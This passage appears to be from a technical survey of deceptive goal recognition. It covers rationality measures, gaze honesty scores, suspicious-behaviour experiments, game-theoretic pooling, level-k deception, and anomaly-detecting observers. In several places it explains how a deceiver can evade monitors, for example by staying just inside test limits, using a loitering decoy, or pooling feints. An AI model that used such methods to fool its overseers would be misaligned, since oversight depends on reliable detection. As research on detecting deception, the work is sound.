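The formula differs from the standard one in two ways. First, it omits the 1, so if β were fixed, any waste common to all the goals would cancel exactly and a loop would leave the probabilities unchanged. Second, β is no longer fixed. Waste lowers R, which lowers β and brings the probabilities closer together.

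Suppose goals A and B are each 10 units from the start by the shortest route. The agent has taken a route that would make its whole trip 12 units long if it is going to A and 14 if it is going to B.

1. The cost differences are 2 for A and 4 for B.
2. R is the larger of 10/12 and 10/14, which is 0.83.
3. With γ at 2, β is 0.83 squared, or 0.69.
4. The weights are exp(−0.69 × 2) ≈ 0.249 and exp(−0.69 × 4) ≈ 0.062.
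5. A's probability is 0.249 / (0.249 + 0.062), or 0.80.

If β had stayed at 1, A's probability would have been 0.88. If the agent wastes another 10, so that the totals are 22 and 24, R falls to 0.45 and A's probability falls to 0.60. With β fixed at 1, A's probability would still be 0.88.

In the looping example, also with γ at 2, the first goal's probability starts at 98% and falls to 58% on the second visit, 43% on the third and 34% on the tenth, which is almost an even split between three goals. At the end of the zigzag, the gap between the most and least likely goals is only seven percentage points, compared with nearly 60 under the standard formula.

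Removing the 1 also stops the probabilities from flattening when an observer uses the shortcut that needs only the agent's start and current position. Masters and Sardina had blamed the flattening on a loss of numerical precision, but the real cause was the same 1, acting in the opposite direction because the shortcut leaves out most of the cost. *Expecting the unexpected* shows that the shortcut can give the same probabilities and ranking as the full calculation. But R still depends on the whole journey, so an observer who records only the current position cannot calculate it.

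The choice of units is a practical problem. R is a ratio and has no units, but Δ is an amount of time, distance or money. Since β cannot exceed 1, an observer who counts in minutes will get far more extreme probabilities than one who counts in hours. For the convoy, counting in units of ten minutes matches the earlier setting of 0.1 per minute. The new formula then gives the airport a probability of 84% when the convoy arrives at the branch. After an hour of circling, R is one third, and the airport's probability falls to 40%, with the port at 32% and the hospital at 28%.

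The measure can also give earlier warning of a feint than the ranking alone. When the convoy drives north on its way to the port, R stays at 1 until the branch, because the route so far is a perfect route to the airport. Once the convoy turns onto the coast road, R falls to 0.8 in under four minutes and to 0.6 in ten. An alarm set at 0.8 would sound about 21 minutes before the convoy reached the port, while the ranking does not put the port first until the last 15 minutes. The airport still ranks first when the alarm sounds, but the observer has reason to doubt that the convoy is going there.

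Masters and Sardina suggest two such uses. A system could flag possible deception when its confidence drops below a threshold, or it could store an agent's score and request extra surveillance, perhaps by a person, the next time the agent appears. They tested neither use, and the right threshold would depend on how often honest agents fall below it.

### What the measure cannot tell

Changing β never changes how the goals rank, because it multiplies every cost difference by the same positive number. If a decoy ranks first under the standard formula, it also ranks first under the self-modulating one, though the observer is less certain of it.

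Some deceptive behaviour does not lower the score at all. A convoy that takes the south road to the port is following an optimal route to both the port and the hospital until it reaches the crossroads. R stays at 1 until then, even if the driver chose the road because it hides the destination. In Masters and Sardina's earlier experiment, the routes that avoided every truthful step were on average only 15% over the optimum, and a route 15% over the optimum never scores below 1/1.15, or about 0.87. An alarm strict enough to catch such a route could also go off for an honest driver who took 15% longer than necessary.

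A low score does not show that anyone is deceiving either. If the observer's list omits a village ten minutes along the coast road, a convoy that honestly takes the quickest route there scores 0.6. A convoy that drives north to the port because roadworks have added 25 minutes to the south road also scores 0.6. If the observer knew about the roadworks, it would calculate R as 1, because the northern route is now the quickest. A driver who misses the turn by accident gets the same score as one who wants the observer to expect the airport.

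A low score is therefore evidence against the combined assumptions that the list is complete, the costs are right, and the agent is competent and honest. Some assumptions also concern the world. Masters and Vered include the choice between a static and a changing environment among the standard assumptions of such models, and a road that closes halfway through the journey would violate the static one. The observer has to test other explanations, of which bad planning is probably the most common, before concluding that behaviour that fits no honest goal is deceptive.

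### Agents that plan badly

The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent knows the best action and sometimes fails to take it. But people often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes of this second kind. Its agent draws a random limit on how many possible states it will explore, searches until it reaches that limit, and follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again when the partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

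The observer uses this model to infer the agent's goal from its actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. As it sees new actions, it extends the plans, gives more weight to hypotheses that match the actions, drops those that match poorly, and occasionally brings back a goal it had dropped. Because the hypothetical agents plan only a little at a time, the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

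The difference is clearest when an agent fails. In one test domain, coloured gems lie behind locked doors in a maze, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its key on one locked door without noticing another behind it. The cost-based methods assume that the agent can still reach its goal, so they cannot infer a goal that the agent has just made impossible. The planning model comes to rate the blue gem as the most likely goal, because a short-sighted agent that wanted that gem would use up its key too soon.

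Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model with eight people who watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. The human sample is very small, but there is a plausible reason for the gap. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, the Boltzmann model kept rating the wrong gem as the more likely goal, because it treats undoing an earlier move as a fairly ordinary mistake.

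In a computer-intrusion domain with 20 goals, the planning model ranked the real goal first in 87% of cases after three quarters of the actions. The ordinary Boltzmann program did so in 5%, no better than guessing, but it had failed to finish its calculations. When the researchers concentrated those calculations on the states in the routes it would be given, which no observer could do in practice, it scored 100%. The planning model's advantage in that domain therefore came from needing less computation, not from modelling the agent more accurately. On routes by five human players, the planning model ranked the real goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task.

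Under this model, behaviour that looks deceptive may instead be the result of short-sighted planning. Short-sighted planners go wrong in particular places, where a bad choice looks good at first. A detour in such a place is weak evidence of deception, and a detour that even a short-sighted planner would avoid is stronger evidence. But the model's hypotheses include no deceptive agents, so an observer using it would attribute a deliberate feint to bad planning, if the model could account for the feint at all. An observer who allows for more kinds of incompetence will mistake more deception for incompetence.

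An observer can also learn how a particular agent behaves instead of assuming a general theory of its mistakes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) collects examples of the agent pursuing each candidate goal and trains one policy per goal to imitate them. The observer then compares a new, partial record of the agent's behaviour with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy is the closest match.

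In one illustration, a person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two equally quick routes lead to the store, but this person always takes the northern one, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who considers only travel time can't tell which destination they are heading for, but one who knows they always walk through the park to the store infers that they are going to work.

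In a simulated version with two goals, all three variants of the method identified the goal every time from the first 20–40% of the route. An earlier method, which learned optimal behaviour for each goal, scored 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested an agent that made pointless turns before every move. With six goals and 30% of the route visible, the simplest variant scored 0.84 and the earlier method 0.57.

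The preprint of *GRAIL* describes the gains on such behaviour as a consistent 0.1 to 0.3. The conference version's results are more mixed. With only two goals, two of the three variants did worse than the earlier method, and the earlier method often did better when the agent behaved optimally. The biases were also artificial and perfectly regular, unlike real habits.

An observer could use this method to recognise a deceiver's habits as easily as a walker's. If the convoy has gone north on every past trip to the port, the observer will learn that a northward turn is consistent with the port. But the observer needs to know the real destinations of those past trips, and the method relies on the convoy behaving the same way now. It is also limited to the same closed list of goals as the cost-based methods. Because it doesn't explain the habit, it cannot distinguish the bridge-avoider from the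 deceiver either.

### Where people look

Rationality tests, planning models and imitation all rely on the agent's actions. A second signal can help if the agent needs it to do the task and finds it hard to fake. Human gaze is one such signal, because people look at places and objects while planning what to do with them. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* (Le, Singh and Miller, 2021) combined gaze with movement in two studies.

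In the first study, 30 people moved a vehicle carrying a VIP across a grid with three to six possible destinations. Each person played three rounds of ten maps. In the first round, they went to the goal. In the second, they tried to mislead an observer with their route, without knowing that anyone would use their gaze to infer the destination. In the third, they knew this and tried to mislead with both their route and their gaze.

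The second study used existing recordings of 40 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a board game in which players claim railway routes between cities and can block each other. Some players, unlike the others, knew that their opponent could see where they were looking, and tried to manipulate their own gaze.

To decide how far to trust a glance, Le and colleagues define an *honesty degree* for each goal:

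h = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05·(d − 350))),

where d is the time in milliseconds that the person has looked at the goal. The idea is that a typical fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds, so a longer stare may be a pretence. At 300 milliseconds h is 0.92, and at 400 it is 0.08. The models lower the probability of a goal with a low honesty degree. They also credit some of the time spent on it to other goals that the person could have seen out of the corner of an eye.

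The 350-millisecond threshold in this definition comes from the length of a single fixation, but the published formula adds up all the fixations on a goal. Two ordinary glances of 200 milliseconds are therefore enough to make a goal look dishonest, and the honesty degree may work partly as a general penalty on whatever a player looks at most.

Le and colleagues compared nine models. For seven of them, the table gives the average probability assigned to the real goal over a game. In *Ticket to Ride*, the "goals" are the routes the player later claimed.

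| Evidence used | Grid: honest | Grid: deceptive route | Grid: deceptive route and gaze | *Ticket to Ride*: natural gaze | *Ticket to Ride*: deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 62% | 35% | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Moves, with the rationality measure | 57% | 34% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Gaze at face value | 62% | 38% | 24% | 49% | 42% |
| Gaze adjusted for honesty | 43% | 37% | 33% | 52% | 57% |
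| Moves and gaze at face value | 64% | 38% | 30% | 49% | 45% |
| Moves and adjusted gaze | 64% | 39% | 41% | 54% | 59% |
| Moves and adjusted gaze, with the rationality measure | 60% | 37% | 37% | 54% | 59% |

When people faked their gaze, observers who assumed it was honest did badly. On the grid, the adjustment raised the combined model from 30% to 41%, but moves alone gave 40%. In *Ticket to Ride* the gain was larger, from 45% to 59%, and moves alone gave only 12%. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A player can remember one destination on a small grid and avoid looking at it, but must keep checking the map to plan a railway across North America.

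Adjusting for suspicion about gaze did less harm to inferences about honest players when the observer also used their moves. In the honest round on the grid, the adjustment cut the probability of the real goal from 62% to 43% with gaze alone, but the probability stayed at 64% when moves were included. In all three rounds on the grid, the combined model with adjusted gaze also settled on the right goal earlier than the model that used moves alone.

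The rationality measure never improved these figures, and it lowered them on the grid. Le and colleagues explain that the measure can even out the probabilities but cannot raise the real goal's probability above the others. The test is slightly unfair, because Masters and Sardina designed the measure to make an observer less confident, not more accurate. On the grid, the real goal started with slightly more than an even share of the probability on average, so evening out the probabilities would tend to reduce it. The result still matters to anyone hoping to find a hidden goal by detecting irrational behaviour.

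Le and colleagues also use an honesty degree for the whole scene, which accounts for how far the player's gaze strays from the moving vehicle. It fell below 0.5, their threshold for deception, when players manipulated their gaze. It stayed higher in the second round, when the same players took misleading routes but looked around naturally. So this test detects deceptive gaze, but a person who deceives only by choice of route can pass it. All the players did the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences between rounds.

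### What people find suspicious

Human guards don't calculate a rationality measure, and what alarms them may be something else. In 2026 Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, a study by researchers at King's College London, Monash and Bar-Ilan, used goal recognition to generate three kinds of behaviour that they expected people to find suspicious:

- *obfuscation*, in which a dangerous goal stays about as probable as some harmless one;
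- *loitering*, in which the agent moves aimlessly near a dangerous goal, at about the distance where that goal becomes certain to rank first;
- *deception*, in which the agent keeps breaking off its approach to a dangerous goal to head purposefully for some irrelevant place.

The researchers recruited 30 people online and showed each of them 15 videos, which gave 430 valid trials. The videos showed robots moving boxes in a warehouse, robots driving around a hospital, and trucks and planes delivering chemicals. The participants knew which outcomes were dangerous, and the researchers had warned them that some of the robots might be trying to steal boxes or sabotage a scanner. Participants could mark an agent as suspicious, then stop it, or declare it safe. For comparison, some agents went straight to a safe goal and others straight to a dangerous one.

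| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Steps before suspicion | Actions between suspicion and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 4.4 |

Participants marked the direct approach to a dangerous goal as suspicious at least as often as any of the three generated behaviours. That approach is perfectly rational, so it would score 1 on the rationality measure. People were responding to where the agent seemed to be going, which is not part of the measure. Masters and colleagues describe the generated behaviours as significantly more suspicious than the baselines, but by frequency this is true only for the safe baseline.

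Participants were slower to suspect agents that used deception or obfuscation. On average, they let these agents come within about 11 or 12 steps of a dangerous goal before reacting, compared with nearly 15 for agents that loitered or approached directly. The delay could give a real attacker time, although most participants still stopped the agent.

The study can't show whether strange behaviour is suspicious in itself, because every agent that behaved strangely was also heading for a dangerous goal. A robot that wandered about and then plugged itself into its charger would have been a useful comparison. The 23% suspicion rate for agents that went directly to a safe goal suggests that honest agents would often be suspected, particularly in the delivery task, where participants were much more likely to suspect a harmless delivery. The number of false alarms would depend on how rare dangerous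 agents are.

People took longest to decide whether to stop the agent when it loitered, about eight actions' worth of time. Masters and colleagues point out that a deceiver could exploit this by having one agent loiter as a decoy while a second goes to the real goal. A monitor that flagged agents with a low rationality measure would have the same weakness, because the loiterer would score low and the second agent, on a direct route, would score 1.

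## Allowing for an agent that knows it is watched

A *sceptical observer* allows for deception by asking how likely an agent would be to make the observed move, given its goal and its reasons for hiding that goal. The calculation still uses Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B. Honest agents head for their own goal, and deceivers head for the other one. If a share q of the agents deceive, an agent bound for A moves towards A with probability 1 − q, and an agent bound for B does so with probability q. After a move towards A, the observer calculates

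P(A | move towards A) = 0.5·(1 − q) / (0.5·(1 − q) + 0.5·q) = 1 − q.

A's probability is 0.8 if 20% of agents deceive, 0.5 if half do, and 0.1 if 90% do. The same move can therefore be good evidence for A, good evidence for B, or no evidence at all, and the observer can't tell which from the move alone. A general warning to expect deception, like the one participants received in the earlier path-planning experiment, doesn't give the observer a value for q either.

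The share of agents that deceive can also differ between goals. Suppose a convoy is going to either the airport or the port, with equal probability. Airport convoys have nothing to hide and always go north at the fork. Half of the port convoys also go north, to mislead the observer, and the other half go south. A convoy that turns south must therefore be going to the port, while one that turns north has a 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%, probability of going to the airport.

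### Why the moves stop carrying information

These calculations treat q as fixed, but an agent that knows how the observer reasons will adjust its behaviour accordingly. Suppose the observer can guard only A or B. The agent gains 1 if the observer guards the wrong place, and loses c, which is less than 1, by starting in the wrong direction.

If fewer than half of the agents deceive, the observer does best to guard the place the agent is heading for. A feint then earns the agent 1 − c and an honest move earns nothing, so more agents will feint. If more than half deceive, the observer does best to guard the other place. A feint then leads the observer to the real goal, so agents do better to move honestly. The two sides can settle into an *equilibrium*, in which neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, only when exactly half of the agents deceive.

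In that equilibrium, agents bound for A and agents bound for B behave alike, which is known as *pooling*. The observer assigns each goal a probability of 0.5, and each is the real goal half of the time. Its beliefs are not systematically false, but it learns nothing from the move.

Raising the penalty for a feint makes the agent's moves informative only once the penalty exceeds what a feint could gain, and then no agent feints. Below that level, agents mix feints with honest moves, so both must earn the same on average. If a feint carries a penalty c and the observer guards the apparent goal with probability t, an honest move earns 1 − t and a feint earns t − c, so t must be (1 + c)/2. With c at 0.2, the observer guards the apparent goal 60% of the time, even though both goals are still equally likely.

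Convoys can pool by all taking the same road north. This happens if the observer has to send its guards as soon as the convoy turns, and misleading the observer is worth more than twenty minutes to a port convoy. The pooling ends at the branch, where port convoys have to leave the airport road. To learn the destination sooner, the observer would have to change the conditions so that convoys with different destinations no longer gain by acting alike.

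All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent gains by misleading it and loses by feinting. The observer's priors must also be right, and each side must expect the other to reason in the same way. An observer that applies Bayes' rule correctly but believes 20% of agents deceive when 90% do will assign a probability of 0.8 to a goal whose real probability is 0.1.

### Deceived while rational

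*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) examines the same problem for *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. If the sender and receiver have opposed interests, equilibrium messages must be uninformative, because anything that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, so the receiver should ignore them. Yet Crawford points out that deception often succeeds in such contests.

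Before D-Day, for example, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. The Germans concentrated too much of their defence on Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford's other example comes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there. This true signal deceives Cao Cao because he is suspicious and assumes that the fires are a trick. He takes the Huarong Road and is caught.

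Crawford explains such cases with *level-k* reasoning. In experiments with unfamiliar games, people tend to start from a simple model of the other players and take only a few steps beyond it. For messages, the starting point (level 0) is a sender who tells the truth or a receiver who believes the message. A level 1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level 2 player to level 1, and so on. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao was at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites Truth-Default Theory, according to which people assume that others tell the truth, so credulity is a plausible starting point.

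In Crawford's model, the population also includes *sophisticated* players, who know how common each kind of player is and respond optimally. If sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as it would be without messages. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of level-k receiver. That message can also fool a sophisticated receiver, even though the receiver has responded correctly to the senders it was most likely to meet. Similarly, an observer who knows that 20% of agents deceive is right to give the apparent goal a probability of 0.8, but that goal will still be wrong a fifth of the time.

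The sophisticated sender in this model never tries for the more valuable of its two possible wins. The Allies would have gained more by attacking an undefended Calais than an undefended Normandy, but the Germans knew that too. An observer that guards the target a deceiver would most like to reach may therefore be guarding the decoy.

Real senders and receivers don't pool completely. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message in the same range. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose b higher. In equilibrium with b = 2, messages would carry no information and receivers would always choose 3. But senders who saw higher numbers still tended to send higher messages, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have. Many choices fitted level-k reasoning,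 in which a level 1 sender adds b to the true number, a level 1 receiver subtracts b from the message, and a level 2 sender adds 2b.

### A buyer, a seller and two fruits

Unlike cheap talk, actions can reduce an agent's own reward, and a sceptical observer can make use of this. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this with a buyer and a seller who have different depths of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

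An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, gaining its value minus the number of steps. The seller sees this choice and knows the distances, but doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one, gaining its value minus the price, which goes to the seller. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. They meet only once, and the seller begins by treating every possible preference as equally likely.

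A buyer that considers only the first choice compares r − d for the apple with (10 − r) − (10 − d) for the orange, where r is the apple's value and d its distance. The apple is better exactly when r is greater than d, so an honest choice is easy to interpret. The simulation builds five levels on this:

- The level −1 buyer makes each choice on value and cost alone.
- The level 0 seller assumes it is facing that buyer. If the buyer walks 8 steps for the apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 and charges slightly less than that.
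- The level 1 buyer predicts the level 0 seller's prices and takes them into account when it chooses the first fruit.
- The level 2 seller assumes it is facing a level 1 buyer and interprets the choice accordingly.
- The level 3 buyer plans against the level 2 seller.

The level 0 seller is a naive observer, so a buyer can profit by deceiving it. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If buyers made no random errors, an honest buyer would fetch the orange and gain 0.5, then pay about 9 for another orange and gain 0.5 again. A level 1 buyer eats the apple instead, at a loss of 0.5. The seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1 to this buyer, so it prices the two fruits about equally. The buyer then gets the orange for about 5 and gains about 4 in total, compared with 1 for the honest buyer.

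The level 2 seller disregards only some of the buyer's choices. When the apple is very close, a level 1 buyer takes it whatever its preferences, so the seller ignores the choice and prices the fruits equally. But when a buyer walks past a nearby orange to reach a distant apple, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a level 1 buyer with any other preference would have taken the orange.

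As a result, the level 3 buyer manages only small ruses, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise acts much like the level 1 buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning more deeply levels off, at least in tasks like this one. The agents' deception and suspicion came from maximising reward with a model of the other agent, without being programmed in, and depended on the buyer and seller having conflicting interests.

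### Measuring deception and scepticism

Alon and colleagues used three measures from information theory. The first is the *mutual information* between the buyer's preferences and its choice, which measures how much the choice could reveal to someone who knew the buyer's real policy. The other two use *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. One compares the seller's beliefs before and after the choice to measure how much they changed. The other compares the buyer's real policy with the policy the seller assumes to measure how wrong the seller's model is.

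The two-goal example shows how these measures come apart. Here the observer assumes that 10% of agents deceive:

| Agents that really deceive | Information in the move | Change in the observer's belief | Error in the observer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 2.54 bits |

An agent that deceives 90% of the time reveals as much as one that is honest 90% of the time, and an observer with the right model could recover the agent's goal. If it deceives 50% of the time, no model could recover anything about its goal. The observer can calculate only the change in its own belief, which is the same in all three cases, since the other measures require knowing the agent's real policy.

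In the shopping task, the level 1 buyer's choices carried much less information than the honest buyer's, particularly when one fruit was close. The level 2 seller's beliefs changed less than the level 0 seller's, and didn't change at all when one fruit was very close. The level 2 seller also modelled the level 3 buyer much more accurately than the level 0 seller modelled the level 1 buyer.

### The price of too much scepticism

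Each seller assumes that the buyer is exactly one level below it, but the buyer's actual level may be higher or lower. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an observer overestimates how cunning a simple agent is. They used the *ultimatum game*, in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. Both keep their shares if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if it refuses. The simulated pairs played 12 rounds.

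Some senders have no theory of mind. One kind makes random offers, and another starts at about zero and raises its offer only after a refusal, up to a fixed limit. A level 0 receiver can usually tell the two apart from the first offer. It refuses low offers from the second kind to get higher ones, but accepts any tolerable offer from a random sender, because refusing would change nothing. A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by pretending to be random, and a level 2 receiver knows about the pretence.

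This knowledge helps the level 2 receiver against a level 1 sender. But it needs five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the level 0 receiver. Its worst mistake is with the simple sender that raises its offer after a refusal. That sender's low opening offers don't fit the level 2 receiver's idea of a cunning sender, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts them. Because the receiver never refuses, it never sees the sender raise its offer, which would correct its belief.

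Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism behind paranoia, though their study contains only simulations. The more immediate problem for an observer is an incomplete list of hypotheses. The level 2 receiver considered random senders and level 1 senders, but had dropped the simple sender that a level 0 receiver recognises at once. The two-goal calculation avoids this mistake by keeping honest agents among the possibilities, with a weight of 1 − q.

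The effect also depended on noise. The level 2 receiver read a deceptive strategy into a random sender's offers only when it expected deceptive senders to choose their actions precisely. When all the non-random agents chose much more erratically, it took the random sender for a careless level 1 sender instead.

Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation. An agent at level k may have to solve one planning problem for every chain of possible models, and the number of chains grows as the number of models raised to the power k. With three models and three levels, there are 27 problems, each of which may be hard on its own. The shopping study cites an estimate that people reason to an average depth of about 1.6 levels.

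### An agent one level deeper

An observer that reasons to any fixed depth remains vulnerable to an agent that reasons one level deeper. A level 0 observer has models only of agents that don't think about it. To recognise a level 1 deceiver, it would need to become a level 2 observer, with a model of an agent that contains a model of the observer. A level 3 agent could then simulate that observer. To correctly model every agent capable of modelling it, an observer would need a complete model of itself, which leads to the logical problems of self-reference.

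In Bayesian terms, the observer has given the true explanation a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the probability goes to whichever wrong explanation fits best. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in another version of the ultimatum game. The level 1 sender's first offer is too high for a sender whose offers start near zero, so the level 0 receiver decides that the sender is random. After that, the sender can make low offers in every round.

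The receiver's calculation helps the deceiver avoid detection. With 11 possible offers, a random sender makes each one with probability 1/11, so every sequence of 12 offers has the same probability, (1/11)^12. A sequence of identical low offers is therefore as likely to come from a random sender as a varied one. The deceiver kept on average 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the deceiver's type, and the receiver didn't change its behaviour.

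### Noticing that no model fits

A person watching those offers would soon suspect that they weren't random, even without knowing what the sender was planning. Alon and colleagues add this kind of suspicion to the observer and call the result the *ℵ-IPOMDP*. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that plans while uncertain about other agents' beliefs, and ℵ (aleph) stands for the agents outside the observer's models. They compare the deceiver to a parasite that enters an ant colony disguised as an ant. Its appearance may fool the guards, but its behaviour could give it away, because it eats when it should be working.

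For each kind of agent it knows about, the observer runs two tests after every round:

1. *Is the behaviour typical?* If the actions should be independent of each other, the observer compares how often each one has occurred with how often the model predicts it. With a tolerance δ of 0.3, for example, an action that should occur half of the time may occur between 35% and 65% of the time. If the actions depend on earlier ones, the observer simulates many sequences from the model and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It then checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well as the simulated ones. A run of identical offers compresses too well to pass as random.
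2. *Is the reward typical?* The observer compares its total reward so far with the totals in simulated games against that kind of agent. A parameter ω sets the range it accepts.

If the agent fails either test for one model, the observer drops that model permanently. Once it has dropped every model, it concludes that it can't model the agent and stops relying on its beliefs about the agent. Like Masters and Sardina's rationality measure, this procedure can raise an alarm without identifying a goal. Unlike that measure, it compares the agent's behaviour with specific predictions, so even perfectly efficient behaviour can raise the alarm.

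The observer then needs a response. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer, so both sides get nothing. This is a *grim trigger*, a threat of permanent non-cooperation. The threat deters the agent before the observer carries it out, because an agent that reasons deeply enough to deceive the observer can also predict the refusal.

In these simulations, the deceiver still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a believable total. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But against one kind of deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no protection, because the alarm ended the game.

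The second game has two possible payoff tables. One player chooses a row and may know which table is in use, while the other chooses a column and has to infer the table from the row player's choices. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, and neither sees the payoffs until the end. A level 1 row player misleads a level 0 column player about which table is in use, and the column player can lose 4 points in a round as a result. A level 2 column player recognises the deception and wins 2 points a round from the deceiver, who wrongly attributes its losing position to random choices.

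Alon and colleagues gave the new tests to the level 1 row player, the deceiver, which now needed protection itself. Since the payoffs were hidden, it could rely only on the test of typical behaviour. Once that test failed, it switched to *minimax*, choosing the row with the best worst case. In this game, that meant playing honestly. The column player's best reply then gave both players zero.

### What the alarm depends on

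The tests can mistake honest agents for deceivers. With ω at 0.3, the observer accepts totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its simulations. About 60% of the totals from an agent that really matches the simulated model would fall outside this range at any one round, and the observer never restores a model it has dropped. This helps explain why strict settings often ended games with senders that really were random. No setting worked best against every kind of sender.

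A wrong prior, a careless mistake or an unusually generous partner can also make an agent look unfamiliar. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well each model fits, and including models of agents at every lower level. They didn't test either change, but both would help keep an innocent mismatch from leading to permanent retaliation.

A deceiver that knows the tests can predict exactly when they will fail and stay just inside the limits. The simulations allow for this, and the observer still gains because the disguise becomes harder to maintain. An observer that can only record its suspicions would lose much of that benefit, because the agent would have no punishment to avoid. So would an observer that meets the agent once and detects the deception after the damage is done. Even when the observer can respond, the agent has to believe that it would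 do so despite harming its own interests.

### Observers that learn

An observer that meets the same agent repeatedly can estimate its habits from experience instead of assuming them in advance. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests this over 400 simulated journeys across grids with five possible destinations. The observer, a neural network trained beforehand on honest routes, predicts the destination after seeing 40% to 60% of a journey. It then learns the full route and the real destination and updates its model, and the agent learns what the observer predicted.

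Agents whose deception assumed a fixed observer did well at first against one that learned, but the observer gradually came to associate their routes with the real destination. It also got better at predicting the destinations of agents that only reacted to its latest prediction, because each correction came one step too late. Agents that anticipated how the observer would learn kept it uncertain throughout the 400 journeys, but took slightly longer routes.

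The observer's learning still helped in a related test, where a pursuer used the observer's predictions to intercept the agent. The pursuer caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the increase was slowest for the agents that anticipated the learning.

These agents had the advantage of seeing the observer's predictions after every journey, which a real observer could keep hidden. The study doesn't show how well they would have done without that feedback, or against an observer that anticipated their changes. The observer had an advantage too because, like *GRAIL*, it was trained on past journeys whose real destinations were known.

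Past behaviour can also mislead an observer about an agent's motives. Crawford mentions a model by Sobel (1985) in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do the same until they can gain enough from a lie to justify losing their reputation. So an observer that estimated q from a hundred routine journeys could have an accurate figure for routine journeys and still be wrong about one with more at stake.

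## Recovering a reward function from honest behaviour

An observer without a list of candidate goals has to estimate how much the agent values every action in every state. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) because it infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the cost function of an optimal control system by watching it run.

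Dropping the list removes one source of error, because a convoy bound for an unlisted warehouse no longer has to look like a convoy bound for the port. But the observer now has infinitely many hypotheses instead of three. To choose between them, an IRL method needs four inputs:

- the states, the actions and the probability of each next state (the *transition function*);
- the *discount rate* γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it;
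- the observed behaviour, either as trajectories or as a full policy;
- a *behavioural model*, which states how the agent gets from its reward function to its policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning outputs a reward function, or a set of them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reports that most methods model the agent as optimal, as Boltzmann-rational, or as maximising causal entropy.

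### From Ng and Russell to maximum causal entropy

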